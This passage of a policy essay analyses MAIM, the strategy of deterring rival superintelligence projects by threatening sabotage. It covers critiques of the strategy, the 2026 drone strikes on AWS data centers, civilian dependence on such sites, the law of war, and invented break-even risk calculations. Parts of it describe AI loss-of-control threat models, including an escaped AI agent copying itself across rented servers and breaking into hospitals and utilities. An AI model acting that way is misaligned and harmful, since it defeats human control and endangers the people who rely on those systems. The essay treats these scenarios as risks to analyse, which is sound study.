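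Drawing the line slightly earlier, at models that could start a recursion, would not remove the difficulty. A model that gets better at ordinary programming usually gets better at AI research too, so a ban on one would also restrict the other. A model's abilities can grow after training as people find better ways to use it. Developers cannot reliably predict what their own next model will do, and a foreign agency would have to judge it from a distance.

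Abecassis therefore suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at the concentration of computing power in large data centers. Those are easier to monitor, and an attacker would not have to guess at a model's abilities. But this line would also block or delay many useful kinds of AI, and the people who would have benefited from them would lose out. He accepts the delay because he wants to prevent advanced AI from being developed at all, not to manage its final stages.

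Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the later line leaves rivals enough time to act, since most projections put months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws work despite vague words like "reasonable", and governments can explain themselves as events unfold. If all else fails, a government can use an early act of sabotage to let a rival know it has crossed a line.

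The power grid is a weaker precedent for MAIM than it looks, because a state can stay on the safe side of that line by leaving the grid alone, while a state that wants the benefits of AI has to keep moving toward the line in MAIM. A vague limit therefore makes an accidental crossing more likely. If the first clear warning is an attack, it will harm some of the people who depend on the target.

### Whether losing a project is enough of a threat

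Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, question whether the threat of sabotage would deter a determined rival. A state that gives up its project loses it, just as it would if the project were sabotaged, but a state that continues has some chance of succeeding first. Giving up therefore saves a state little.

Such a state is hard to deter by denial alone. Suppose a government values superintelligence at $10 trillion and a serious attempt costs $200 billion. If sabotage would succeed half the time, the attempt is worth $5 trillion on average, 25 times its cost. Sabotage would have to succeed more than 98 percent of the time to make the attempt worth less than it costs.

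Abecassis doubts that sabotage could come close. Developers can return to a saved copy of their work, and an attack is unlikely to reach all of the hardware before someone notices. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of the machines it could have. He reports that in exercises where people play the governments of the United States and China, the two sides often sabotage each other's projects and both continue more slowly.

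If denial is too weak, the threat has to include something worse than losing the project. In the invented example, with sabotage that works half the time, the extra punishment would have to cost the rival about $9.6 trillion each time to remove the incentive to try. That is close to a third of annual US output, and more than any attack on a few data centers would cost. Abecassis also concludes that MAIM would probably have to rely on threats against targets outside AI, which are more dangerous. The threat would then depend on harm to the population, as nuclear threats do.

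The calculation assumes that governments care only about average outcomes, which they do not. Abecassis himself notes that leaders tend to avoid risk and might not want to make a vast investment in a project that a rival could wreck. But he thinks fear of being second could push them to take the risk.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. A state that expected sabotage would have to spend money on protecting its project, which would slow it down. It might also choose safer methods if rivals reserved their worst threats for risky ones such as a recursion. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know its intentions and could "justifiably consider sober next steps". Those steps are higher on the escalation ladder, so this part of the reply brings back the wider threat that worries Abecassis.

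The value of slowing a project depends on the danger. If the danger is losing control, each month of delay gives researchers more time to make the AI safe, which may benefit everyone if the researchers use the time well. If the danger is domination, a delay protects rival states only if they catch up or reach an agreement before it ends.

### Whether anyone could win a decisive lead

Wildeford and Delaney doubt the domination scenario's assumption that one state could get far ahead of the others. In 2025, China was only about six months behind the United States, and AI was improving at a pace that other countries could follow. A state that fell behind could steal its rival's model. Nuclear powers could probably protect enough of their weapons to retaliate against a country with superintelligence, so they could still resist it.

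If this is right, a government that sabotages a rival to save its own independence endangers the people near the targets to prevent a threat that does not exist. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a small lead could become a large one very quickly if it included the first recursion. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Hendrycks and Khoja add that most leading AI companies are planning for a recursion, and that governments cannot stake their security on the companies being wrong.

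Mazarr has a different reason for doubt. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields. Discoveries have to pass tests and factories have to make new products, so even a brilliant AI would take years to change the balance of power. He worries more about a series of smaller disasters, such as a terrorist group designing a disease with AI or a model causing harm on its own. Attacks on another country's data centers would do little about most of these.

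His alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, begins with promises by Washington and Beijing not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would watch the other closely, keep up in AI, and prepare its society to withstand attacks and accidents, for instance by protecting power and water systems and planning for disaster recovery. He also proposes hiding, dispersing and hardening data centers. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also propose making the AI industry more resilient to discourage conflict.

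This proposal has much in common with civil defense. Better protection for power and water helps residents whether the danger comes from a foreign state, a criminal or a malfunctioning model. But it offers less against an AI that has escaped control and is far more capable than the people defending themselves. Dispersed and hardened AI projects would also be harder to stop in that case, which is why Hendrycks and Khoja want to keep them exposed.

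### Inspection and verification

Inspection could make both kinds of mistake less common. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest checking where advanced chips are and using AI to help inspect data centers. If inspectors in the earlier example cut the share of harmless projects that raise an alarm from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, about 79 percent of alarms would be real. The government that fears a miss and the resident who fears a needless attack would then agree about when to act.

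Inspectors also make promises more credible. If two states agree to hold back and neither can check, each must worry that the other is continuing in secret, and the one that breaks the agreement first gains the most. Arnold accepts that AI might one day help with inspections, but notes that the tools did not exist when he wrote and might arrive too late. Hendrycks and Khoja describe the research since their paper as early but promising. In RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), published with the University of Pennsylvania, contributors argue that traditional arms control does not suit this technology well.

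A state also needs a reason to let inspectors in, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to provide one. A government that fears an attack might open its data centers to prove that they are harmless. Abecassis objects that this is circular, because the threat depends on detecting a forbidden project, which depends on the inspections that the threat is supposed to bring about. A state could avoid this problem by threatening something it can already see, such as a rival's other AI projects or wider economy, but he compares that to blackmail and doubts that anyone could trust the resulting inspections without very close scrutiny.

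The objection is not decisive, because governments already know something about each other's AI projects. Large data centers are hard to hide, and intelligence agencies watch them. This partial knowledge might support a limited threat, which might win limited access, and so on. Governments also have reasons to accept inspection without being threatened. If each fears losing control of its own AI, or fears that the other will lose control of its AI, both gain from proof that neither is taking that risk. After meeting in Beijing in May 2026, the American and Chinese leaders told their representatives to set up a channel for talks on AI, which gave the two governments a place to begin discussing such proof.

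### The debate in 2026

Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, moved the discussion closer to American policy in August 2026 with *Superpowers and AGI*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington. The report concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human performance on a wide variety of tasks. Stokes examines how AGI would affect the rivalry between the United States and China, assuming that AGI is imminent or already exists rather than predicting when it will arrive.

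Stokes argues that the first country to build AGI would not automatically dominate, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth, weapons or influence at a reasonable cost. He describes five ways AGI could shift power: economic growth, control over information, new military capabilities, a large-scale loss of control, and political effects at home and abroad. Only the loss of control would directly threaten everyone's life. The new weapons could kill many people in a war, but the other three mostly concern the two states' relative power. Stokes also warns that nobody may be able to tell when AGI has emerged, so a government planning to intervene would face the problem that Arnold describes.

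In the published summary, Stokes recommends "a scenario exercise to test when and how" the United States might stop China from developing AGI. He also wants the government to open diplomatic channels, cushion AGI's effects on American society, and prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first. The summary does not mention military strikes.

According to Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, the body of the report does discuss strikes. Stokes writes that a country that had fallen behind could try to sabotage the leader's systems, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He adds that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions", but says this would cross a major threshold in relations between the two countries. He treats strikes as an option for the government to assess, along with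 the risk that they would start a general war.

According to press reports, he said at an online event about a week later that American agencies, including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency, should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. Headlines presented him as urging the United States to consider strikes. That is accurate but easy to misread, because neither the summary nor his reported remarks include a recommendation to carry one out.

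Stokes's plan is narrower than MAIM because the exercise he proposes is only about stopping China. Under MAIM, the same threat restrains both countries, and the United States would accept that China might sabotage an American bid for dominance. Stokes's exercise could help the United States keep its position, but it would not protect Americans or anyone else from an American project that escaped control. His trigger also differs from MAIM's, since Hendrycks and Khoja consider "AGI" too vague a threshold for a threat of sabotage because a rival could not tell what it had to avoid.

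William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, objected to attacking at all. He said that striking data centers over how China might use them in the future would be "the height of recklessness".

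## Finding who depends on the data centers that would be attacked

Hartung says attacking data centers would be reckless, and whether that is true depends partly on who would be hurt. A strike on one building can stop payments in another city and destroy the records of a company in another country, so an assessor needs a list of the ways people depend on the site. A map is less useful here than for a missile silo, where the danger comes from the explosion and the fallout downwind.

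| Group | How an attack could hurt them | What to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and neighbors | Explosions, fire and debris | How many people work each shift, and who lives close by |
| Customers of the same power or water supply | Blackouts and water cuts | Whether the site has its own power plant or shares a substation with homes and hospitals |
| Users of services in the same buildings | Loss of money, work, medical records or data | Which banks, hospitals and agencies use the site, and where they keep backups |
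| People in third countries | Any of these harms, in a dispute between other governments | Which country hosts the site, and what its residents know about the risk |

A lost service counts toward the individual risk only if the loss could kill someone, for example by keeping a doctor from seeing a patient's drug allergies. The assessor can state other losses next to that figure, as with the harms of conquest.

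### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and Iran responded by firing drones and missiles at several Gulf states. On March 1 its drones struck two data centers in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power and storage to other organizations. Another drone landed near an AWS building in Bahrain and damaged it (Chan, 2026, *Iran's revenge*). Analysts believe these were the first deliberate air strikes on data centers in any war.

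AWS arranges its buildings so that customers' services can keep running after an accident. Each of its regions has at least three "availability zones", separate sites with their own power and cooling, all within 60 miles of each other. If three zones share the work equally and one fails, the other two must each do 50% more work. If two fail, the last one must do three times its usual work. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, the strikes took out two of the three zones in the UAE.

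The explosions damaged the buildings and cut their power. Firefighters also shut off the backup generators, and the water they used ruined more equipment. About 60 AWS services failed or worked badly, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. Three large banks in the UAE reported disruption, as did two payment companies and Careem, an app for taxis and deliveries.

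Companies that could move their work elsewhere recovered fastest. EnterpriseAM's *AWS signals its Mideast services aren't coming back online soon* reported a few days later that Careem, the food delivery app Talabat and the trading app Sarwa were working again, as companies moved to AWS sites in Europe, the United States and Asia. EnterpriseAM's website had also gone down, and its staff restored the missing material from copies in their office systems. The app and contact center of Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank were still down, so its customers could not check their accounts by phone, though they may have been able to use cards and branches. Drivers and couriers presumably lost work while the delivery apps were out.

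The buildings took far longer to recover than the apps. Further Iranian attacks damaged the Bahrain sites in March and April and took the whole region offline. At the end of April, AWS still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted and expected repairs to take several months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). On September 15, AWS gave up on recovering data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones, according to Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). AWS says most customers had already moved, using backups or copying data they could still reach.

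Amazon did not say whether any of its employees were hurt, and press coverage that week mentioned no deaths at the three sites. There is also no public account of patients dying because a hospital lost its systems. Such deaths would be hard to trace in a country under attack, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that there were none.

*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that, according to Iran's Fars News Agency, Iran attacked the Bahrain site to learn how such centers helped its enemy's military and intelligence services. A drone strike seems unlikely to reveal that. The American military uses AWS, but no outsider has shown that it used these buildings. An Air Force contractor told reporters that the more sensitive government work stays in facilities inside the United States, though some contractors' data may have been affected.

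*Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense research institute RUSI, argues more plausibly that Iran wanted to restore deterrence by harming America's Gulf allies and American companies. That would be deterrence by punishment, with bank customers in Abu Dhabi among those harmed for decisions made in Washington and Jerusalem.

It is doubtful that the punishment worked. The Middle East Institute, a research organization in Washington, argued in May that the Gulf states would keep building AI data centers because they still had the money and the same reasons for wanting them. But one British data center company suspended all its investment in the region after one of its buildings was damaged.

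The attacks also led to others. American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centers in Tehran on March 5, according to Hickey, Glick and colleagues (2026), in *In the Line of Fire*. Iranian news agencies then published a list of sites, linked to American technology companies, that Iran considered legitimate targets. About a month after the first strikes, an attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai.

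### What the strikes can and cannot show

The case is good evidence that data centers are vulnerable to attack. Drones that cost far less than a data center put two sites out of use for months, and backup arrangements designed for accidents failed when an attacker hit several sites at once. The case also shows that a company with a copy elsewhere can restore its service long before anyone repairs the building.

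The Gulf strikes are much weaker evidence about MAIM. Iran openly attacked general cloud sites that served thousands of ordinary customers, during a war that had already begun. A state carrying out MAIM would be trying to stop a particular AI project, probably in peacetime and, at least at first, in secret. A strike on a site that only trained AI models might not cut off any banks. On the other hand, the Gulf strikes did not start the war, so they are little help in estimating the chance that a MAIM attack would start one. Iran was also hitting airports, hotels and oil facilities that week, which makes it impossible to separate the harm done by the lost computing from the rest.

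On October 20, 2025, a little over four months before the drone attacks, a software fault at AWS in northern Virginia disrupted banks, logistics and government offices in many countries for most of a day. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* counts more than 6.5 million website outages, though that number probably refers to user complaints. The disruption spread around the world because many AWS customers elsewhere relied on systems in Virginia. The drones did far more damage, but mostly to customers of two regions.

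The escalation ladder ranks cyberattacks below physical ones. That order makes sense as a measure of hostility, but it may not match the number of civilians affected. A cyberattack that spread through shared software could affect more people than a missile strike, even if they recovered within a day. An attack confined to one training run would avoid this problem, but an attacker may not know in advance how far a fault will spread.

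### Whether remote sites protect the public

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends building large AI data centers in remote places, an idea it calls "city avoidance," after the nuclear term. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, report that developers already plan to build 67 percent of new American facilities in rural areas because energy is cheaper there. The planned sites include a 7.2-gigawatt campus on 13,000 acres in Montana, which already has missile silos, and a 40,000-acre campus in rural Utah.

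The size of these sites protects people outside them from explosions. The Montana campus would cover about 20 square miles, so if it were square, a missile aimed at the center could miss by two miles and still land on company property. Conventional warheads also produce no fallout, so people downwind would be far safer than those near the silos. Staff and construction workers on the site would be in the most danger.

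Avoiding cities works less well elsewhere. A third of new American facilities will not be rural, and companies have good reasons to put some computing near cities. They can train, or create, a model almost anywhere, but serving it, or running it to answer users' requests, works better near the users because the answers arrive sooner. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) cites this as one reason companies choose different locations for training and serving.

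Some of the largest planned sites are in other countries. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements to build advanced AI data centers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. One of these data centers, the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi, would be the largest AI facility outside the United States. American, Chinese and other companies are also investing heavily in data centers in Johor, a Malaysian state next to Singapore. If one great power attacked another's AI project at one of these sites, it would be attacking a third country, and most of the workers and neighbors at risk would have no vote in either power.

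Brookings notes that the host government cannot promise safety in a negotiated agreement. Companies could build underground or install air defenses, but these are expensive and may not stop repeated swarms of cheap drones. Hendrycks and colleagues would also object to some of this protection, because MAIM depends on leaving projects exposed. The UAE would then accept a risk to people on its territory to keep a balance between Washington and Beijing.

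Building a data center far from people does not protect those who use its services. Customers in Dubai would have lost access to the same accounts even if the AWS buildings had stood in the middle of the desert.

### Whether an attacker could spare everyday services

The second protection that Hendrycks and colleagues propose is to distinguish dangerous AI projects from ordinary services and leave the services alone. This would be easy if companies trained new models in some buildings and ran everything else in others. A strike on a campus used only for training would delay the next model while the current one kept running elsewhere.

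The separation is often incomplete. Vogt and Kollars report that companies are refitting existing data centers to hold both ordinary processors and AI chips, so an AI project could be in the same building as a bank's records. Companies can also use the same chips to train models at one time and to serve customers at another. According to Brookings, the consulting firm McKinsey expects serving customers to use more energy than training from 2027, while a study by the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI found the trend unclear. If McKinsey is right, the public will directly use a growing share of AI computing.

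The project that Hendrycks and colleagues fear most would be especially hard to distinguish from ordinary commercial computing. Their example of an intelligence recursion begins when a developer makes 10,000 copies of an AI that can do excellent research. Running those copies is the same kind of computing as serving 10,000 customers. Nobody could tell the two apart from satellite images or electricity bills alone. Inspectors inside the building might be able to, which is a strong reason to want them.

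An AI that had already escaped control could be even harder to isolate. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University study from October, that running a model takes far less computing power than training it. An escaped AI could therefore run in places that are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the one where it was trained. In their main scenario, an AI agent runs on rented machines in a data center that leases space, and breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities. Bombing the building could cut off any other tenants, and it would not stop the AI if it had copied itself elsewhere.

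Hendrycks and colleagues reasonably answer that states should improve their cyberattacks so that they seldom need bombs. An agent who corrupted the data for one training run, or made its chips fail slightly more often, would delay the project and might not affect anybody else. The public is much better protected if sabotage stays at that level. But the most precise methods also require the most knowledge of the target, and a state that lacks that knowledge may use blunter ones.

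### Attacks on the power supply

The blunter methods on Hendrycks and colleagues' escalation ladder include cyberattacks on the power plants that supply data centers and, one rung higher, physical attacks on them.

Colgan and colleagues studied whether American officials could lawfully stop a dangerous AI inside the United States by cutting its power. One obstacle they identify is backup equipment, which kept data centers running in two recent events when they lost their connection to the grid. They do not discuss foreign attacks, but the finding suggests that if an attacker cut the supply to an area, homes, shops and small clinics without generators would lose power first, while the data center could keep running until its fuel ran out.

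If a one-gigawatt power plant sends half its output to a data center, an attack on the plant could also cut power to about 375,000 to 500,000 homes, by Vogt and Kollars's rule of thumb that 20 megawatts supply 15,000 to 20,000 American homes. A well-run grid can usually replace the power from one lost plant, but an attacker might also hit substations or several plants at once. Long blackouts can kill people. Texas counted 246 deaths from the winter storm of February 2021, when much of the state lost power, and most of the victims died of cold.

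The inference could be wrong for particular sites. Some newer training centers have no backup generators for their AI chips, because a training run can stop and resume later. Some developers are also building power plants beside their data centers to avoid waiting for a grid connection. Brookings finds that American developers are doing this faster than developers in most other large economies, and the proposed Utah campus would have its own nine-gigawatt plant with a dedicated gas pipeline. An attack on a plant that supplied only its data center would harm few neighbors and stop the computing sooner.

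An attacker who wanted to spare the neighbors would also do better to target a data center's cooling units, which are often outdoors, than the public grid. Destroying enough of these units can shut down the whole site. A government that threatened sabotage could promise to attack only equipment on the site, and Hendrycks and colleagues could add that promise to their proposal without weakening it much.

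### The law on attacking data centers

Under the principle of distinction, a state may attack a data center only if it is a military objective. To count as one, it must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying or disabling it must offer a definite military advantage at the time. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that an uncertain or merely potential advantage is not enough.

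A data center can pass this test if, for example, it processes military intelligence or runs AI for military operations, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, the most detailed legal analysis of the March strikes. A contract between Amazon and the Pentagon would not be enough, because the particular building has to serve the armed forces or be about to. A later Just Security article adds that an attacker has to assess each object separately, so an army that has found one bridge to be a military objective still has to examine the next.

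Under the prevailing view, an attacker must treat an object as civilian if there is doubt about its status. This makes Iran's stated aim a poor legal defense, since an army must establish a building's role before attacking it and cannot attack it to find out. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) takes the question of military use seriously but stresses that the public record does not establish such use for these sites. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) is more critical and argues that such strikes risk being indiscriminate.

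Many data centers serve both soldiers and civilians. According to Hickey and colleagues, operators often keep military and civilian data on the same machines, separated only by software. Lawyers generally agree that military use can turn the whole building into a military objective, but they disagree about what happens to the civilian part. Suppose one server hall in a hundred processes intelligence. The United States and Israel hold that if an attacker cannot hit that hall alone, damage to the other 99 does not count against the attack. The ICRC holds that it does count, so the attacker must weigh it and look for a more precise method, such as a cyberattack on the military servers.

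That weighing of civilian harm against military advantage is the rule of proportionality, and backups can reduce both. Destroying a building gains the attacker little if the army has copies of its data elsewhere, and it harms civilians less if the hospitals have copies of theirs.

The rule leaves out much of what the public would suffer. It counts deaths, injuries and physical damage, including indirect harm the attacker could foresee, such as a hospital losing a critical system. Lawyers have not settled whether a system that merely stops working counts, but they agree that inconvenience does not. By Just Security's reading, an attacker could ignore people in Dubai having trouble reaching their bank accounts unless this led to something like severe hunger. A lawful attack could therefore cost many people their wages or savings. An assessor who counted only the harms that the law counts would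 miss most of what happened in March.

Data center staff are civilians, and nobody may target them unless they take a direct part in the fighting. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that this protection may become less certain as armies rely more on private engineers. Hickey and colleagues give the example of someone refining an AI model that identifies military targets. An enemy might claim the right to attack that person.

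People near a data center may not know that it has a military role. Israel's military reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands. UNIDIR warns that when an army keeps its computing in a neutral country, its enemy may be tempted to strike there and widen the war.

A state carrying out MAIM would find these rules hard to meet. They apply only in an armed conflict, and a missile strike on another country's data center would itself begin one, so the attacking state would first need a right to use force. The United Nations Charter allows self-defense against an armed attack. Training an AI model is not an armed attack, though some governments claim a right to act against one that is about to happen. The state would then have to show that the project already served the rival's armed forces or almost certainly would. A fear that the project might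 one day bring dominance looks much like the potential advantage that the ICRC rejects. In the earlier example, only 27 percent of the alarms about rival projects were real, which is far too uncertain for a rule that gives civilians the benefit of the doubt.

Supporters could reply that the law did not anticipate a machine that might kill everyone, and that no government would let a treaty stop it from preventing that. They are probably right about what governments would do, and in the loss-of-control case they may also be right morally. Their argument is less convincing in the domination case, where the public's lives may not be at stake.

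### Making civilian services easier to save

The law also requires defending governments to take feasible steps to protect their own civilians from attack, which could include keeping military work out of buildings that hospitals and banks use. South Korea has a separate defense data center, and when North Korea attacked it in 2017, civilian services were unaffected. Separating military from civilian work is harder for armies that depend on commercial companies for the most advanced chips, as Israel says it does. SMEX, a digital rights group in the Middle East, still wants governments and operators to accept a strict separation.

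Civilian customers can do more to protect themselves. The March strikes suggest that a copy of their data in another region matters more than a second copy nearby. Rules that require banks to keep customers' data inside the country can prevent banks from storing a copy in another region. Governments could relax these rules in emergencies or agree with a trusted neighbor to hold each other's backups. Hospitals can keep recent patient records on paper or on a computer in the building.

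Unlike hardening an AI project, these measures would not conflict with MAIM, because backups at a hospital don't make the data center harder to sabotage. They could make an attacker more willing to strike a site, since the strike would harm fewer civilians and the rule of proportionality would more easily permit it. The same worry applies to fallout shelters, but it is weaker here because fear of cutting off banks and hospitals was not enough to protect the data centers damaged in the UAE.

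## Comparing the public's risk with and without the sabotage threat

Supporters of sabotage threats can argue that the threats save lives even though an attack on a data center would hurt bank customers, hospital patients and people who share its power supply. If a threat makes a much larger disaster less likely, people could be safer with it, even with those harms included. As with nuclear deterrence, the test is to add up the risks people face with the threat and without it, then compare the totals.

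The comparison should add up three dangers. People could lose control of a superintelligence. Somebody could use AI to kill on a large scale, for instance by designing a disease. Governments could also go to war over AI, and a threat of sabotage might make such a war more or less likely.

### The race as the baseline

Supporters of MAIM compare it with an unrestrained race, in which the United States and China each try to build superintelligence first. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that a rival may win such a race, that it may start a war, and that humanity may lose control of what it produces. Losing to a rival need not kill anyone, but war and loss of control threaten lives directly. Racing makes loss of control more likely because safety work takes time, and a government that fears coming second has a reason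 to skip it. Racing makes war more likely partly because nobody can count AI abilities the way they count missiles, so two governments could each expect to win.

In an earlier paper, *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) list five risks that could each do harm comparable to killing 100 million people. A misaligned AI could take over. A group that controlled AGI could use it to dominate the world. States could fight a preventive war to stop a rival from growing stronger. Smaller disruptions could pile up until society collapsed. Or people could gradually hand power over to AI systems that each did what their owners wanted.

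Sabotage could help with the first two, because both may depend on a project that a rival could find and stop. It would do little about accumulating disruptions or a gradual handover, which could come from thousands of ordinary AI systems in many countries.

The argument that the public gains most from a working threat begins with the chance that everyone dies. If the threat cut that chance by one percentage point over a decade, each person's risk of death would fall by about 100 in 100,000 a year. That reduction is ten times the highest yearly risk that Britain's safety regulator accepts for the public. It would save about 80 million lives on average, most of them in countries outside the AI race.

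The threat of sabotage could also protect residents of the racing countries from their own governments, by making it less attractive to gamble with their lives. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that governments may take such gambles, endangering everyone else too, to avoid falling behind. A leader might accept a sizable chance of losing control of an AI because the alternative was a rival's victory. Ordinary people share the danger but would gain much less from winning.

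The Manhattan Project had a stricter standard. Some of its scientists feared that the first atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. A government that accepted a 1 percent chance of an AI killing everyone would be taking a risk more than 3,000 times as large. Nobody can yet calculate whether a superintelligence would obey, the way Compton's colleagues could calculate whether the air would burn, so his limit is hard to apply to AI.

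The obvious objection to the threat is that it could start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja blame the AI race for that danger rather than MAIM, since they expect "unstructured preemption" between governments even without a declared policy. They think a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting its rivals' best models.

They also deny that the threat is coercive, because they see the bid for total dominance as the aggression and sabotage as self-defense. That argument may settle who would be to blame for a war, but it doesn't affect how many people the war would kill.

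Whether their reply works depends on how likely preventive war is without the threat. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to think it unlikely. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a project, and the two leading countries both have nuclear weapons. It is hard to imagine one of them going to war over research that looks harmless. In the early 1960s, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear program and decided against it, even though China did not yet have a bomb.

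Rendall and colleagues also give reasons on the other side. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take that risk again if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which the United States and China could already fight over.

An unrestrained race may also be the wrong baseline. President Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but Rendall and colleagues do not think that China is yet bent on racing to superintelligence. If the alternative is ordinary competition, the threat of sabotage would remove less danger, and it could push China into the race it was meant to control. On the other hand, leaders who think superintelligence is science fiction are less likely to go to war over it, but they are also unlikely to guard against losing control of it.

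### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Suppose a race carries a 5 percent chance, over a decade, of a catastrophe that kills 10 percent of the world's people, and that a threat of sabotage cuts the chance to 4 percent. A person's risk of dying in the catastrophe falls from 5 in 1,000 to 4 in 1,000.

Suppose the threat also makes a war more likely, and that the war would kill 5 percent of people. Each percentage point added to the chance of war then adds 0.5 in 1,000 to a person's risk of death. The threat therefore lowers a person's overall risk only if it raises the chance of war by less than two percentage points. The break-even formula for nuclear deterrence gives the same limit (1 point × 10 percent ÷ 5 percent) and can be used to recalculate it for other inputs.

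| Case | Fall in the chance of catastrophe | Share the catastrophe kills | Share the war kills | Break-even rise in the chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 point | 10% | 5% | 2 points |
| The catastrophe kills everyone | 1 point | 100% | 5% | 20 points |
| The war is much worse | 1 point | 10% | 30% | 0.33 points |
| Both of these | 1 point | 100% | 30% | 3.3 points |
| The threat works a fifth as well | 0.2 points | 10% | 5% | 0.4 points |
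| The "catastrophe" is foreign domination that kills few | 1 point | 0.1% | 5% | 0.02 points |

The answer differs by a factor of a thousand between the second row and the last, although the threat works equally well in both. This is because the threat prevents an AI that kills everyone in the second row, but foreign domination that kills few people in the last. The last row counts only deaths, so people who would risk a great deal to avoid foreign rule could still want the threat.

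A small chance of extinction also raises the break-even substantially. If the catastrophe had a 1 in 10 chance of killing everyone and otherwise killed 10 percent of people, it would kill 19 percent on average, and the break-even would rise from 2 points to 3.8. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely but possible should therefore consider the threat more beneficial than it is in the starting case.

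If the war stayed conventional and killed nobody abroad, people outside the two countries would gain from the threat, however much it raised the chance of war. If the war became a large nuclear exchange, the famine study described earlier suggests that about 80 percent of people in neutral countries could starve. They would then break even if the threat raised the chance of such a war by only an eighth of a percentage point. A neutral government should therefore worry more about whether a war would go nuclear than about whether sabotage would start one.

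### How sabotage could lead to war

The chance of war is the product of the probabilities of several steps, as in Hellman's estimate for Cuba. A government has to attack a project, the victim has to respond with force, and the exchange has to grow into a war.

Suppose that in a race with no declared policy, there is a 20 percent chance over a decade that one power seriously sabotages the other. Suppose also that the victim responds with force 30 percent of the time, and that a quarter of those exchanges become wars. The chance of war is then 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.25, or 1.5 percent. If a declared threat doubles the chance of sabotage and leaves the other two rates unchanged, the chance of war rises by 1.5 percentage points to 3 percent, and a resident in the starting case would still be slightly safer with the threat. If the threat triples the chance of sabotage, the chance of war rises by 3 points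 and the resident would be worse off.

Hendrycks and Khoja could accept all of this and reply that their proposed rules should reduce the risk at the second step, by making a victim less likely to respond with force. Cutting that chance from 30 to 15 percent would offset a doubling of sabotage. Their claim that MAIM adds stability therefore depends on the rules reducing forceful responses at least as much as the policy increases sabotage. A government that announced the threat without negotiating the rules would increase sabotage without making victims less likely to respond with force.

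Past attacks on weapons programs are some guide to the second step. Iraq did not strike back after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iran did not answer the Stuxnet worm with an open military attack. But it answered the American and Israeli attack of February 2026 with missiles and drones. Neither country had nuclear weapons. China would have far more ways to respond, and more reason to fear what might follow.

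Victims can also misread what an attacker means. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door simulation of a crisis between the two countries, which Swaine helped organize. The American players meant their moves to show restraint, but the Chinese players took them for preparations to fight.

The same mistake could easily happen with sabotage. A spy who breaks into a data center's network to see what is running there uses much the same methods as one who plans to wreck it, so an agency that discovers the break-in has to guess its purpose. The attacker may see it as the mildest step on the escalation ladder while the victim prepares for the next one.

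*Who's Driving?* (2025) presents a formal model in which the mere belief that a rival is making progress can lead to a preemptive strike before anyone has built AGI. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe RAND exercises in which participants advised on an imaginary national security crisis over AI. How seriously participants took options that could undermine stability depended partly on how strongly they believed that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage.

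This gives some support to Mazarr's worry that a declared policy of sabotage could create the fear it is meant to manage, although AI companies already describe AGI as a decisive prize.

### Whose losses the game models count

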